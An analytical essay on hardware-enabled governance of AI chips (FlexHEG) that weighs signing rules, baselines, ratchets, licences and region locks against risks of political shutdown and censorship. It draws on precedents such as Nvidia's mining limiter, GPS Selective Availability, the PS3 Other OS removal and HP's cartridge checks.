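The threshold for extensions cannot be very low either. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to a stricter ruleset, secretly extend the old one, and keep using it in some of its data centres. Chips can attest to the version they are running, but a government might claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each signing key inside a tamper-proof device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions. How this would work still needs research.

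They also consider accepting the veto. If advanced AI could affect everyone's survival, perhaps its development should stop whenever a major state withholds consent. The veto would be easier to accept if research chips stopped but chips used to deploy AI, particularly in critical systems, could fall back to a baseline.

If chips instead ran without restrictions after expiry, and renewal needed four of five signatures, any two parties could free the chips by refusing to sign. That would help owners, but two states that wanted to exceed a training cap could also refuse to renew it and wait for it to lapse.

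Petrie and colleagues describe a voluntary version, which they call a binding commitment. The owner of some FlexHEG chips commits them to a ruleset for a fixed time and cannot withdraw early. Others can verify the commitment and make matching ones. The parties promise to renew some time before their commitments expire, so a failure to renew gives warning before the restrictions lapse. No outside council sets the rules, and an owner who regrets a commitment knows when it will end, but the restraint lasts only as long as everyone who matters keeps renewing.

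In 2024 Russia vetoed the Security Council's renewal of the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Global Issues' *General Assembly debates Russia’s veto of DPR Korea sanctions panel* (2024) reports one speaker's point that the panel would cease to exist within weeks but the sanctions would remain. The veto had this effect because the monitoring lapsed by default unless it was renewed, while the sanctions continued without a vote. The designers of a chip regime could make the same mistake by putting an expiry date on the auditors who check the signers' conduct but not on the rules.

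The other dispute concerned Iran, whose nuclear sanctions the Council lifted under a 2015 agreement. Any state in the agreement could complain of a serious breach, and the sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*, report that some diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto". A single permanent member can normally veto new sanctions, but under this procedure it could veto the continued relief and so bring the old sanctions back.

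France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the snapback process in August 2025. The resolution to continue sanctions relief got four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *UN / IRAN SNAPBACK*. It needed nine in favour, so it failed without a veto. The UN Secretariat considers the sanctions restored from 27 September 2025. Russia and China still denied this in June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Chips would switch to the default at the set time, leaving no room for such a dispute. That makes a deadline much more reliable, but it also removes the chance to argue that someone triggered it improperly.

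### A baseline that nobody can revoke

A baseline ruleset is a compromise between locking the chip and leaving it unrestricted. A baseline would limit the chip to certain uses, and no signer could take those uses away, whereas the fallback firmware would slow the chip down. Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline to a bill of rights.

One kind of baseline would allow any computation on a small enough cluster. The chips would have to confirm that their cluster was within the size limit and that its connection to the outside was too slow for it to join a larger one. Aarne and Petrie would set the limit near the amount of computing that malicious people could get anyway, for instance from consumer chips. If the limit were 16 chips, a university with 200 could use them all by splitting them into 13 separate clusters, but it could not train one large model across all 200.

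The other kind would allow particular workloads of any size, such as running an approved AI model with its safeguards in place, or a common scientific simulation. An authority would sign each workload as safe, and the permission would be permanent. If authorities approved most popular models, most chips that serve users could run without an operating licence. Only developers would need one, so a signer who refused licences would have power over far fewer people.

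Both kinds protect owners by giving up control, and both reduce safety. A baseline is as hard to patch as the fallback firmware. If its method of measuring clusters had a flaw that let many small clusters work as one, the flaw would stay on every chip whose owner declined the fix. An approved model might turn out years later to be dangerous. If individual states could approve workloads on their own, each might exempt whatever it wanted to run.

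Aarne and Petrie think a good baseline would make several other choices easier. Signers would have less need to vote to extend expiring rulesets, and states might accept a supermajority rule if they would still have something useful after being outvoted. But Aarne and Petrie doubt a major state would agree to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely, and they expect a baseline to be too difficult for early versions of FlexHEG.

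### Rules that can only loosen

Dalrymple's idea of rulesets that restrict later ones would go further than a baseline, but such restrictions are hard to put into code. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ban on rulesets that advantage or disadvantage particular states. Whether a rule breaks that ban is open to argument, and a chip has no reliable way to test it.

A more practical version is a ratchet, under which rules may only become more permissive. The regime can achieve this by dropping forced updates, so that owners install a new ruleset only if they prefer it to the old one. The chips then don't need a way to check whether a new ruleset is more permissive. An owner would know when buying a chip that nobody could later make it report to a government or require a licence.

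That protects very strongly against function creep, at least in the firmware, but it has safety drawbacks. If researchers discovered a new danger, the signers could not tighten the rules in response. They also could not make anyone install a security patch, even if the original firmware failed to block something it was meant to block. And as training methods improved, computations below the original limit might become dangerous.

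A ratchet therefore makes most sense if the rules start very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major incident that convinces governments the risks are real but leaves them unsure how far those risks extend. The governments then pause frontier research and roll out chips that block every workload above a moderate size. The chips go first to data centres that run approved models, and the signers add exceptions as they learn what is safe.

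The ratchet in this plan stops signers from adding restrictions but cannot make them remove any, because removal still needs their signatures. If the signers stop agreeing early on, owners are left with the strictest version of the rules.

Owners may also face pressure to accept updates they are free to refuse. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips used for research could share advanced models only with chips that have later firmware for controlling the models' use. An owner could still keep the old rules but would not get the new models.

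### All chips or none

The methods above limit what signers can do with a ruleset, but an issuer of operating licences can renew most of them and still refuse one owner. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a licence from any one of several states could be enough. With five states, captured signers could then disable an owner only if all five states were captured, which has a 0.03 per cent chance in the earlier example. But a single captured state could license a project that the others wanted to stop, and the chance that at least one is captured is 67 per cent.

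In *d/acc* (January 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed fitting industrial AI hardware with a chip that lets it run only if it receives three signatures a week from three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The same signatures would work on every device, so the bodies could not practically authorise one owner's machine without authorising all the others. The purpose would be to allow an emergency pause that cut the world's available computing by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Buterin repeated the idea in December 2025 in reply to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on data centres, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*.

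This prevents the signers from shutting down only a chosen target, such as a dissident's company or a rival state. An owner whose connection had failed could use a copy of the signatures from anyone else. Buterin argues that it would also be hard to exempt the military, whereas a shutdown enforced by law could easily end up with exemptions. He expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer devices, which would be a small safeguard against function creep.

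General shutdown remains possible and is easy in one respect, because all three bodies must sign and any one of them can stop the machines by refusing. If each has a 20 per cent chance of capture, the chance that at least one is captured is 49 per cent, while the chance that all three are, and can keep the machines running when they ought to stop, is 0.8 per cent. Requiring only two of the three signatures would make both figures about 10 per cent, so Buterin's version favours being able to stop the machines over being able to keep them running.

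A state that pressed one of the bodies to refuse to sign would lose its own industrial AI hardware along with everyone else's. This would discourage abuse, but less so for a country that had little AI than for one that relied heavily on it. The all-or-nothing rule also prevents proportionate enforcement, because the signers could not stop one reckless developer without stopping hospitals and laboratories too.

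The promise to treat all devices alike would be safest in unchangeable hardware. If it were only in firmware, a later update could introduce separate signatures for each device. Buterin regards the scheme as temporary, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

### Why some designers want rules to last

The difficulty of removing a rule, treated so far as a problem, is also a large part of FlexHEG's appeal to its designers. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) states the goal of giving every major player high confidence that none of them could break the agreed rules on its own. Aarne and Petrie write that one of the most important advantages of a shared ruleset is that no single state can suddenly abandon it. A state that makes its own chips could still leave by producing chips without the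 enclosure, but this would take time and give the other states a chance to react.

Durable rules could matter most to a state that is militarily strong but falling behind in AI. It might be tempted to use its strength while it still had the advantage. A lasting veto over how everyone uses AI chips would give it a reason to wait, but a ruleset that any government could repeal after an election would be worth much less to it.

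Rules that are hard to repeal become dangerous if they stop binding only one side. Suppose a state finds a flaw that lets it free its own chips from a training cap. It tells nobody, and when the other states notice and try to lift the cap, it withholds its signature, so they remain bound by a limit it is ignoring. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this could make a shared ruleset unacceptable to key states.

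They explore the problem with a simple model of two rival powers. Cooperation is worth 1 to each of them, and winning an AI race is worth W. If the agreement collapses, there is a probability d of a catastrophe worth 0 to both, and losing the race is also worth 0. The power that breaks the agreement first wins the race with probability q, provided that no catastrophe happens. It does better to keep the agreement if

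W × (1 − d) × q < 1.

With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, a party gains from cheating only if q is above about 0.74. Under an agreement that only verifies what each party is doing, the victim can abandon its restraint as soon as it detects cheating, so q stays fairly close to 0.5. The left side is then about 0.68, and cheating is not worthwhile. Under an enforced ruleset, the victim must first find a way to free its own chips. If that delay raises q to 0.9, the left side is about 1.2 and cheating is worthwhile.

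Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, as long as it addressed the dangers that motivated it. The model probably understates the temptation to cheat, because it treats losing to a rival as no better than a catastrophe. It also leaves out the signers' voting rule, which affects how long the other states stay bound by the cap after one cheats. If all five states must sign a repeal, the cheating state can block it alone. If four must sign, it needs one ally, and if two are enough, it needs three. But a two-signature rule would also let any two states lift the cap before anyone had cheated.

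## From safety rules to content restrictions and political shutdowns

A government may be able to shut down one university's chips without going through the voting rules for changing a ruleset, because it can simply stop renewing the university's licences. Censoring what the chips produce is harder, since most proposed controls measure how much a chip computes and can't interpret the results. A regime adopted for safety could therefore be used to coerce institutions well before it could be used for censorship.

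### Shutdown by withheld licence

Suppose a government requires operating licences so that smuggled chips stop working, and a university has 200 licensed chips. In Petrie's 2024 design, each licence names one chip, so a smuggler cannot run thousands of chips on a single licence. But this also lets an official shut down the university's 200 chips by leaving them out of the next batch of licences.

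Petrie expects regulators to use this power selectively. If a random inspection finds chips missing, the regulator can stop licensing them. The university's chips would stop working in the same way if the real reason were a professor's politics. Petrie does not say who should decide, but suggests it should probably not be the manufacturers, who might want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. A government has the opposite conflict of interest, because it has a reason to refuse its critics.

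A refusal to issue a licence also leaves little evidence. Petrie and colleagues would like authorities to be able to prove how they have used such powers, but they note that it is harder to prove that no licence was issued than to prove that one was, because the licence itself is proof. A regulator could publish every licence so that outsiders could see whose chips had dropped off the list, but the list would be close to a public register of the country's AI chips.

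Petrie's later design for embedded off-switches could in principle make targeting harder. Each security circuit generates a random number, and a licence works only if the issuer has signed that number. The number does not identify the chip, so an issuer that accepted anonymous requests could not single out the university. This would also prevent the issuer from singling out smugglers, which would defeat one of the main purposes of the switch.

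Other features of the design would make targeting easier. Petrie describes a variant without random numbers, in which each request contains the circuit's own identity number. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that someone who stole one key could not license every chip. An issuer could then cut off a whole batch, such as one sold to a particular country, by no longer signing with that batch's key.

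An owner's warning time depends on how long the licences last. With 90-day licences, the university might have three months to go to court, but licences for embedded off-switches would last only days. If regulators demanded proof of use before issuing more licences, owners could not easily save them up. Some schemes would slow an unlicensed chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes one, from the RAND Corporation, in which performance falls to 1 per cent of normal. A job that usually takes 30 days would then take more than eight years, which for most research would still amount to a shutdown.

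### Region locks and licences from several states

A region lock stops a chip that cannot show it is close enough to a trusted server, called a landmark. The chip and the landmark exchange signed messages, and the time this takes sets an upper limit on the distance between them. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

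In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie present region locks as less open to abuse than device licences, because whoever runs the landmarks can choose where chips work but cannot single out individual devices. This is true only if the chips' messages are anonymous. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that if a message identifies the chip, the landmark's operator can shut that chip down by not answering. They suggest making messages anonymous, but add that an operator could ignore every chip that does not identify itself.

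Even a fully anonymous lock lets a government disable all the chips in a particular area. For example, disconnecting the only landmark near a rebellious province would stop every chip there.

If any one of several states could license a chip, no single government could stop it remotely, and trusting landmarks in several countries would do the same for region locks. A government could still make it a crime to use a foreign licence, or have police seize the chips. These arrangements would therefore protect owners better against foreign governments than against their own.

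| Mechanism | Smallest possible target | Who must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for each chip, one issuer | One chip | The issuer |
| Licence for each chip, from any one of five states | One chip | All five states |
| Region lock, chips identified | One chip | Every trusted landmark within range |
| Region lock, chips anonymous | One area | Every trusted landmark within range |
| The same signatures for all chips, as Buterin proposes | All chips | Any one of the required signers |

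Ansari considers remote disablement politically speculative because many states would not accept a single authority with that much leverage over them. Some proposals would divide the authority among independent jurisdictions, but according to Ansari nobody has designed such a system in detail.

The verification-only version of FlexHEG has no off-switch to abuse. Aarne and Petrie add that its users would always know what they were verifying and could refuse, for instance if the demand was illegal. The lack of an off-switch is a technical protection against shutdown, provided that owners never have to accept an update that adds enforcement. The right to refuse is a weaker protection, because verification depends on penalties outside the chip, such as blocking further sales, and a government could threaten the same penalties to get information about a critic's work.

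### Why content is harder to restrict

A chip does the same kinds of multiplication and addition whether a language model is writing a recipe or a political pamphlet. An off-switch only counts operations, so it cannot distinguish between them. FlexHEG's supervising processor has access to far more data, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that any ruleset could simply detect malicious use, which often depends on what people do with a result. For example, a search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them.

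This protects people from censorship less than it might seem to, because a censor can suppress a text without knowing why anyone wants it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that fairly simple detectors on the supervising processor might block some dangerous kinds of biological data, and a detector for banned phrases could work in much the same way.

An owner could probably evade such a detector by changing the numbers that a language model uses to represent fragments of words, then translating them back on an ordinary processor outside the enclosure. A censor would do better to control which models the chips run, which filters run alongside them, or which chips can decrypt a model.

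### A list of approved models

An authority could sign the hash of each model it approves, as it might for a baseline ruleset, and the supervising processor could block all other models. Aarne and Petrie propose something like this as a safeguard against misuse. The authority could turn it into censorship by approving only models trained to avoid certain subjects, which wouldn't require the chip to analyse any text.

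Such a list would affect many people the government had no objection to. Owners often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, and any change to the model changes its hash. A hospital that fine-tuned an approved model on its own records would need a new approval. An authority with thousands of these requests could delay the ones it disliked without openly refusing them.

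An off-switch cannot check a model's hash, so it could not enforce the list of approved models. The issuer could make each licence conditional on a promise to run only those models, but it would need inspectors or informants to find out whether the owner kept it.

The flexHEG designers respond to this risk with a baseline ruleset that leaves small clusters unrestricted. Aarne and Petrie write that sufficiently small models therefore "cannot be universally censored". An irrevocable baseline would be a technical barrier to censorship, but until engineers can build one, the baseline is only a promise. It would also leave the most capable models open to censorship, because they need more chips than the baseline would allow.

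### Required filters

A filter inspects a model's output and blocks or alters anything that breaks a policy. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found such filters at all four vendors in the study: Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Google's customers can choose among five thresholds for each of four categories, such as harassment and hate speech, but they cannot adjust the filters for child abuse material and personal information. A government could censor these services without any control in the chips by ordering the companies to add a category to their filters.

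Chip controls would matter more for people who run models on their own hardware. Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model, but controls outside the model can survive fine-tuning. Unlike an off-switch, a FlexHEG chip could withhold a model's output until the filter had run, and prove to a regulator that it had. None of the four vendors yet offers customers hardware-backed proof of how it ran a model, but Ansari expects they could adapt existing technology to do so within two or three years.

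In Britain, a web filter built to block child abuse images was later used against film piracy. BT, the country's largest internet provider, voluntarily introduced the filter, known as Cleanfeed, in 2004. It blocked web pages on a list compiled by a charity, the Internet Watch Foundation. Film studios later asked the High Court to make BT use the same technology to block Newzbin2, a site that helped its members find pirated films. Mr Justice Arnold ruled for the studios in July 2011, and in October he ordered BT to block the site within 14 days. He found the order proportionate partly because BT already had the technology and used it for a different purpose.

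Newzbin2 gave its users software to get round the block, but closed in November 2012. By then the High Court had ordered Britain's main internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, and in 2014 it extended blocking to sites selling counterfeit goods.

This was not function creep in Koops's sense, because the parties argued openly in court over the new purpose. Copyright law had also allowed such orders since 2003, before Cleanfeed existed. But Cleanfeed reduced the burden on BT, which made the order easier to justify.

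The flexHEG designers Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) argued in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a motivated government could achieve much the same control without their technology, for example by selling powerful chips only to licensed cloud providers and making those providers monitor their customers. They are probably right that this is possible, but the Newzbin2 case suggests that once a cheap mechanism exists, a court may find new uses of it more reasonable. They also recommend legal and perhaps constitutional limits on the rules that chips may enforce. Such limits could give a judge grounds to refuse an order like the one against BT, but the courts, not the chip, would have to enforce them.

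Apple faced similar objections before its filter went into use. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images. Apple's staff would review an account after about 30 matches. The company promised to refuse government requests to search for other material, and planned to use only fingerprints that child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions had supplied. After protests, it paused the plan in September.

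The following month, Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and twelve other security researchers argued in *Bugs in Our Pockets* that software able to scan a phone for abuse images could scan it for anything, so only policy would limit the search. A government could demand additions to the list, and users could not check what was on it because a fingerprint does not show the picture it came from. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022, and in 2023 it defended that decision by citing the risk of a slippery slope. The system never ran, so nobody knows whether governments would have managed to widen what it searched for.

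FlexHEG's designers would guard against hidden rules by making the firmware open source, so that owners could read it and compile it themselves. An owner would then know that the chip required a filter, but might not know what the filter blocked, because open firmware does not reveal encrypted data that the code uses. The 2024 proposal describes safety tests that the evaluator encrypts so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. The chip would run the test and release only the result. If the chip then blocked any model that failed, officials could add political questions to the test without changing the public code. Open firmware also cannot stop a government from openly adopting a bad rule.

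### Encrypted models

FlexHEG chips could also encrypt a model before it leaves them, so that only other FlexHEG chips could run it, and only with certain safeguards in place. Petrie and colleagues call this controlled deployment. It would make models harder to steal and would stop users from removing protections, such as those that keep a model from helping with weapons. It could also give people in less trusted countries private access to models that developers would otherwise keep from them.

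Of the three routes, this one would give a censor the most control over a particular model. The chips would only need to keep the model and its filter together, without evaluating the text or checking every other model. Owners could not remove the filter by fine-tuning, because they would never have the model in unencrypted form. But other models that anyone can download would still run, unless the authorities also imposed a list of approved models. An off-switch could not support this route, because it does not encrypt or decrypt models.

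Controlled deployment might begin for commercial reasons before any treaty exists. Petrie and colleagues recommend developing it with AI chips' existing confidential computing features, which companies already want for protecting their models from theft.

Closing a loophole in a safety rule could also give the authorities new powers. Petrie and colleagues worry that developers might evade a limit on model size by splitting one system into several smaller models that pass work to each other. As one possible remedy, they mention requiring an authenticated connection between an individual human user and a model. This would be meant to enforce the size limit, but it could also show the authorities who was using the model. Few people would notice the change of purpose, so this is a better example of how function creep might begin than an open demand for censorship.

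Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had warned about a comparable arrangement for personal computers nearly two decades before *Bugs in Our Pockets*. Intel, Microsoft and other companies were developing "trusted computing", in which a security chip would let a computer prove what software it was running. Publishers could then release films or documents only to approved programs. In an FAQ published in 2002 and revised in 2003, Anderson argued that this would make remote censorship possible. He expected that the police would first get an order to delete an image of child abuse or a sabotage manual from every compliant computer, and that people suing over copyright or libel would then ask for the same.

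BT's filter expanded from abuse images to copyright, but it ran on a network. Anderson's prediction has mostly not come true on personal computers. Microsoft scaled back its most ambitious plans in the mid-2000s, partly because software companies would have had to rewrite their programs. Security chips became common, and Windows 11 has officially required one since its release in 2021, but computers use them mainly to protect encryption keys and check start-up software. No general system for deleting banned documents has appeared. A capability can evidently go largely unused for 20 years, although public opposition of the kind Anderson encouraged may be part of the reason.

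FlexHEG's designers say they would put their mechanisms only in specialised data-centre chips, never in personal devices. Petrie and colleagues argued in 2024 that this would make the mechanisms of limited use for controlling ordinary political activities. No update can add a tamper-proof enclosure and a second processor to the laptops and phones people already own, but future devices are protected only by the designers' promise. Aarne and Petrie think consumer graphics chips could probably be exempt, but they also discuss restricting widely available chips, as video game consoles are restricted now, to make them harder to misuse.

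Keeping controls out of personal devices also does less to protect people who rely on AI services that run in data centres. For example, a journalist whose laptop has no controls might still search documents with a model that runs on chips that have them.

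## What happened when controls on devices already in use were changed

No government has yet had to lift a training cap or a licensing scheme from AI chips. But companies and governments have changed restrictions on other devices after people bought them. Four such cases have good public records: Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals, Sony's removal of a feature from the PlayStation 3, and HP's blocking of other makers' ink cartridges. Because these cases are hand-picked, they can show what can happen but not how often it does. Three of them also concern consumer products that matter little to national security.

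### Nvidia's mining limiter

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. In response, Nvidia decided on its own to limit mining on its new RTX 3060 card. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that the card's driver (the software through which a computer uses the card) would recognise the calculations for mining Ethereum, a leading cryptocurrency, and cut the mining speed by about half.

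This restriction most resembles a ruleset on an AI chip of the four, because it slowed only one kind of computation. Ethereum mining was easy to recognise because it constantly fetches data from random places in memory. A forbidden kind of AI training would probably be harder to distinguish from a permitted one.

Within three weeks of the card's launch, Nvidia accidentally lifted much of its limit on mining. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reports that the company gave developers and Windows testers a driver that lacked part of the limiting code. Nvidia said it had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew the driver. But people already had copies, and the cards accepted them because they carried Nvidia's genuine signature. The driver had no expiry date, so Windows users could go on mining with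 it indefinitely.

Expiring operating licences would have contained this mistake, because Nvidia could have required a newer version in the next round. Requiring several signers might have prevented it, but only if they had inspected the code separately, since even five governments would have signed the faulty file if they had all trusted the manufacturer's engineers.

Nvidia's repair of the RTX 3060's Ethereum throttle reached only cards that it had not yet sold. Smith explains in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) that cards shipped from mid-May onward did not work with any driver older than a corrected version. Smith guesses that Nvidia burned fuses in the new chips, as it does for rollback protection. Nothing on the box distinguished the revised cards from the old ones. Nvidia announced the change in a few lines near the end of *Metro Exodus Enhanced Edition Game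 Ready Driver*, a page mainly about video games.

In the same month, Nvidia extended the limit to new cards of three more powerful models, this time openly. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling promised a "Lite Hash Rate" label on the boxes and said that cards people had already bought would keep their full speed. PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'* reports that the company had said much the same about the first limiter. In *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (2021), Smith suggests that Nvidia probably needed the labels for legal reasons, because it had originally sold these models without a limit.

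The limiter spread from one model to four in three months, but its purpose did not change. It slowed the mining of Ethereum and some closely related currencies, and Smith never saw it slow anything else. This purpose also suited Nvidia commercially, because the company had launched a separate, higher-priced line of mining processors at the same time. Keeping miners away from gaming cards would also avoid a glut of second-hand cards when the boom ended.

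Nvidia removed the limiter in October 2022, after nearly 20 months, and owners only had to install a new driver. The release notes did not mention the removal, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). Owners discovered it by measuring their cards. PC Gamer tested one card for *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022), and its mining speed rose by 37 per cent with the new driver.

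By then the limiter had no purpose. Ethereum had stopped relying on graphics cards on 15 September, and miners had already found ways around much of the restriction. Nvidia gave up almost nothing by lifting it, so the case is weak evidence of how a company or government would treat a restriction it still found useful. Nvidia also kept its signing key and could presumably put a limiter in a later driver, though owners could avoid that by staying on the old one.

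### Switching off Selective Availability

The US military built GPS for its own use and made the public signals less accurate for national security reasons. This feature, Selective Availability, operated from the satellites, so it affected every civilian receiver in the world and could not be confined to one region. The military switched it off during the Gulf War of 1990–91, because many American troops were using civilian receivers, and switched it back on afterwards. For much of the 1990s, people who needed better accuracy used correction signals from ground stations, some of which the US Coast Guard ran.

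In 1996 President Clinton committed the United States to ending Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of GPS signals, by 2006, with annual reviews from 2000. He ended it in 2000, six years before the deadline (Clinton, 2000, *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*). The Secretary of Defense recommended this after consulting the State, Transportation and Commerce departments and the Director of Central Intelligence. The annual reviews probably helped, because officials would have had to justify keeping the feature each year.

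Clinton announced on 1 May 2000 that the US would stop degrading civilian GPS signals, and the change took effect just after midnight. According to the government's official history, *Selective Availability*, all the satellites changed at once and nobody had to modify a receiver. Civilian accuracy improved by up to ten times, to 10–20 metres or better, which anyone with a receiver could check the next morning.

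The military kept a narrower way to restrict GPS. Clinton noted that it had shown it could deny signals in a particular region when national security was threatened, which made the worldwide restriction less necessary. Similarly, a government might lift a general cap on AI training once it could switch off individual owners' chips. Most owners would be freer, but anyone the government wanted to target would be worse off than before.

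The satellites could also still produce the degradation known as Selective Availability, which officials had set to zero. Six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the board in charge of GPS assured the public that the feature had stayed off and that the United States had no intention of using it again. In the same notice, the board said that GPS was responsive to the country's national command authorities. Civilian users could not tell from measuring the signal's accuracy whether that accuracy would last.

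In September 2007, the U.S. Department of Defense announced that it would stop buying GPS satellites with Selective Availability, starting with the next generation, GPS III (*DoD Permanently Discontinues Procurement Of Global Positioning System Selective Availability*, 2007). It acknowledged that this would not materially improve the system's performance, but it wanted to remove "a source of uncertainty" that had worried civilian users. President Bush had accepted a recommendation to make the change, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007).

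Replacing the satellites has taken far longer than turning the feature off. The first GPS III satellite launched in December 2018, more than 11 years after the decision, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Global Positioning System*. Mediate's *GPS Operations / Modernization Update* (2026), a presentation to civilian users, shows that in mid-April 2026 only nine of the 32 satellites in the constellation were GPS IIIs and the other 23 belonged to older generations. The government has not said whether those older satellites can still degrade their signals, but its 2007 announcements imply that they were built with the feature. The last GPS III satellite launched on 21 April, according to the Department of War's *Space Force Delivers Final GPS III Satellite to Orbit* (2026).

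Part of the delay comes from old satellites outlasting their design life. Five of those in Mediate's count belong to a type that the Air Force launched between 1997 and 2004 with a design life of seven and a half years. All five were at least 21 years old. Removing a latent capability by waiting for old hardware to wear out can therefore take much longer than the hardware's official lifetime suggests.

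### The PlayStation's other operating system

The PlayStation 3, which Sony launched in 2006, had a feature called Other OS that let owners install Linux and use the console as a computer. Sony left the feature out of a slimmer model in 2009 but assured existing owners that they would keep it. But Sony's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010), published on 28 March, announced that an update on 1 April would disable the feature on older consoles because of "security concerns".

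Owners could decline the update, but they would then lose access to Sony's online network, including online play, and be unable to play any future game or Blu-ray disc that required the new firmware. Owners who accepted it lost access to anything they had stored under the other operating system and not backed up. Thousands of people commented on the announcement, and most of the comments still visible are angry, but Sony went ahead. One commenter reported that a British buyer had got an £84 refund from Amazon, about a fifth of the console's price, by citing European consumer law.

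American owners sued Sony over the update. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the case, *In Re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2011), in December of that year, reasoning that Sony had left owners a choice. They could refuse the update and still play existing games and run Linux, and they had no legal right to the online network. Judge Richard Seeborg compared Sony to a carmaker that ran a private driving park and admitted hybrids only if their owners let it disable the battery. Owners might dislike the condition, but if they refused, their cars would still work.

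The judge cited the US Air Force, which had bought PlayStations to use as computers, as evidence that Sony had not forced anyone to give up the feature. An Air Force laboratory had said it would keep using its existing machines but would find it difficult to replace any that broke. The example also shows that if the manufacturer no longer sells anything equivalent, refusing an update protects an owner only as long as the old hardware lasts.

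An appeal court partly reversed the decision in January 2014. Tushnet (2014), in *Ninth Circuit revives consumer claims against Sony*, explains that the warranty claim still failed because Sony's advertising had not specifically promised the feature for ten years and its terms warned that updates could "cause some loss of functionality". But the court revived the claims of unfair competition and false advertising. It accepted, for the purpose of letting the case proceed, that Sony had charged extra for a console that did two things and then made owners choose between them. Tushnet adds that, on the facts alleged, owners could not reasonably have avoided the harm, since they would have lost access to the network if they had declined the update.

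In 2016 the owners' lawyers filed *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval*, asking the district court to approve a settlement. Sony never restored the feature, but a revised settlement eventually set aside $3.75 million, from which owners could claim up to $65 each.

Seeborg's reasoning would be harder to apply to a chip that needs an operating licence. A PlayStation still worked as a console if its owner declined the update, but an AI chip would eventually stop working, so the chip's owner might have a better case against the manufacturer. If a government had ordered the restriction, though, the owner would probably have to challenge the government instead, and consumer law would be little help.

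### HP's cartridge checks

HP's printers can check whether a cartridge has an HP chip and reject it if not, a function HP calls Dynamic Security. On 13 September 2016, many OfficeJet printers stopped accepting other companies' ink. The code had arrived in an earlier update and stayed dormant until that date, so it was already in the printers before owners had a reason to refuse it.

The PlayStation owners had four days' warning to weigh what they would lose, but the printer owners had no such chance, which brings HP's change closer to Koops's idea of function creep. People accept updates because they expect them to fix or improve the device, and HP used an update to restrict what they could buy from its competitors. An AI chip's firmware could also contain a dormant rule. Open-source code would help outsiders find the rule before it took effect, but only if somebody read the code.

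After protests, HP apologised at the end of September for not communicating the change well, and in October it released an optional update that removed the check. Owners had to find and install it themselves. HP kept using Dynamic Security in other printers. In 2018 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle a class action and promised not to reactivate the check on the affected models.

That promise did not cover later models. In 2020 another update blocked other makers' toner in some LaserJet printers, and their owners brought a new suit. The settlement, which a court approved in 2025, gave them no compensation but let owners of certain models decline updates containing the check. Italy's competition authority fined HP €10 million in 2020, partly for failing to tell buyers clearly about the restriction.

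Each settlement covered particular printers, and HP kept its signing key and its commercial reason for using it. Similarly, if a court struck down one chip restriction without limiting what the signers could do next, they might be able to write another rule that differed enough to require a new lawsuit.

### How quickly each side got what it wanted

In all four cases, the party controlling the device could impose or lift a restriction quickly once it had decided to. The long delays came when owners wanted a change that the controlling party opposed, or when the change needed new hardware.

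| Change | Who wanted it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off Selective Availability | The US government | Hours after the announcement |
| Removing Other OS from the PlayStation 3 | Sony | Four days after the announcement |
| Lifting the mining limiter | Nvidia | About four weeks after Ethereum mining ended |
| Removing HP's cartridge check from the 2016 printers | Owners | About a month, by optional update |
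| Settling the PlayStation claims | Owners | Six years to a proposed settlement, without the feature's return |
| Launching the first GPS satellite without Selective Availability | The US government | 11 years |

The times in the first three rows don't include how long the controllers took to decide. The US government committed to ending Selective Availability four years before it did so, and Nvidia kept its limiter until the activity it limited had ended. Each device had a single controller, and none of these changes needed signatures from rival states, so the quick ones don't show how long a council like the one Aarne and Petrie describe would take to agree on a repeal.

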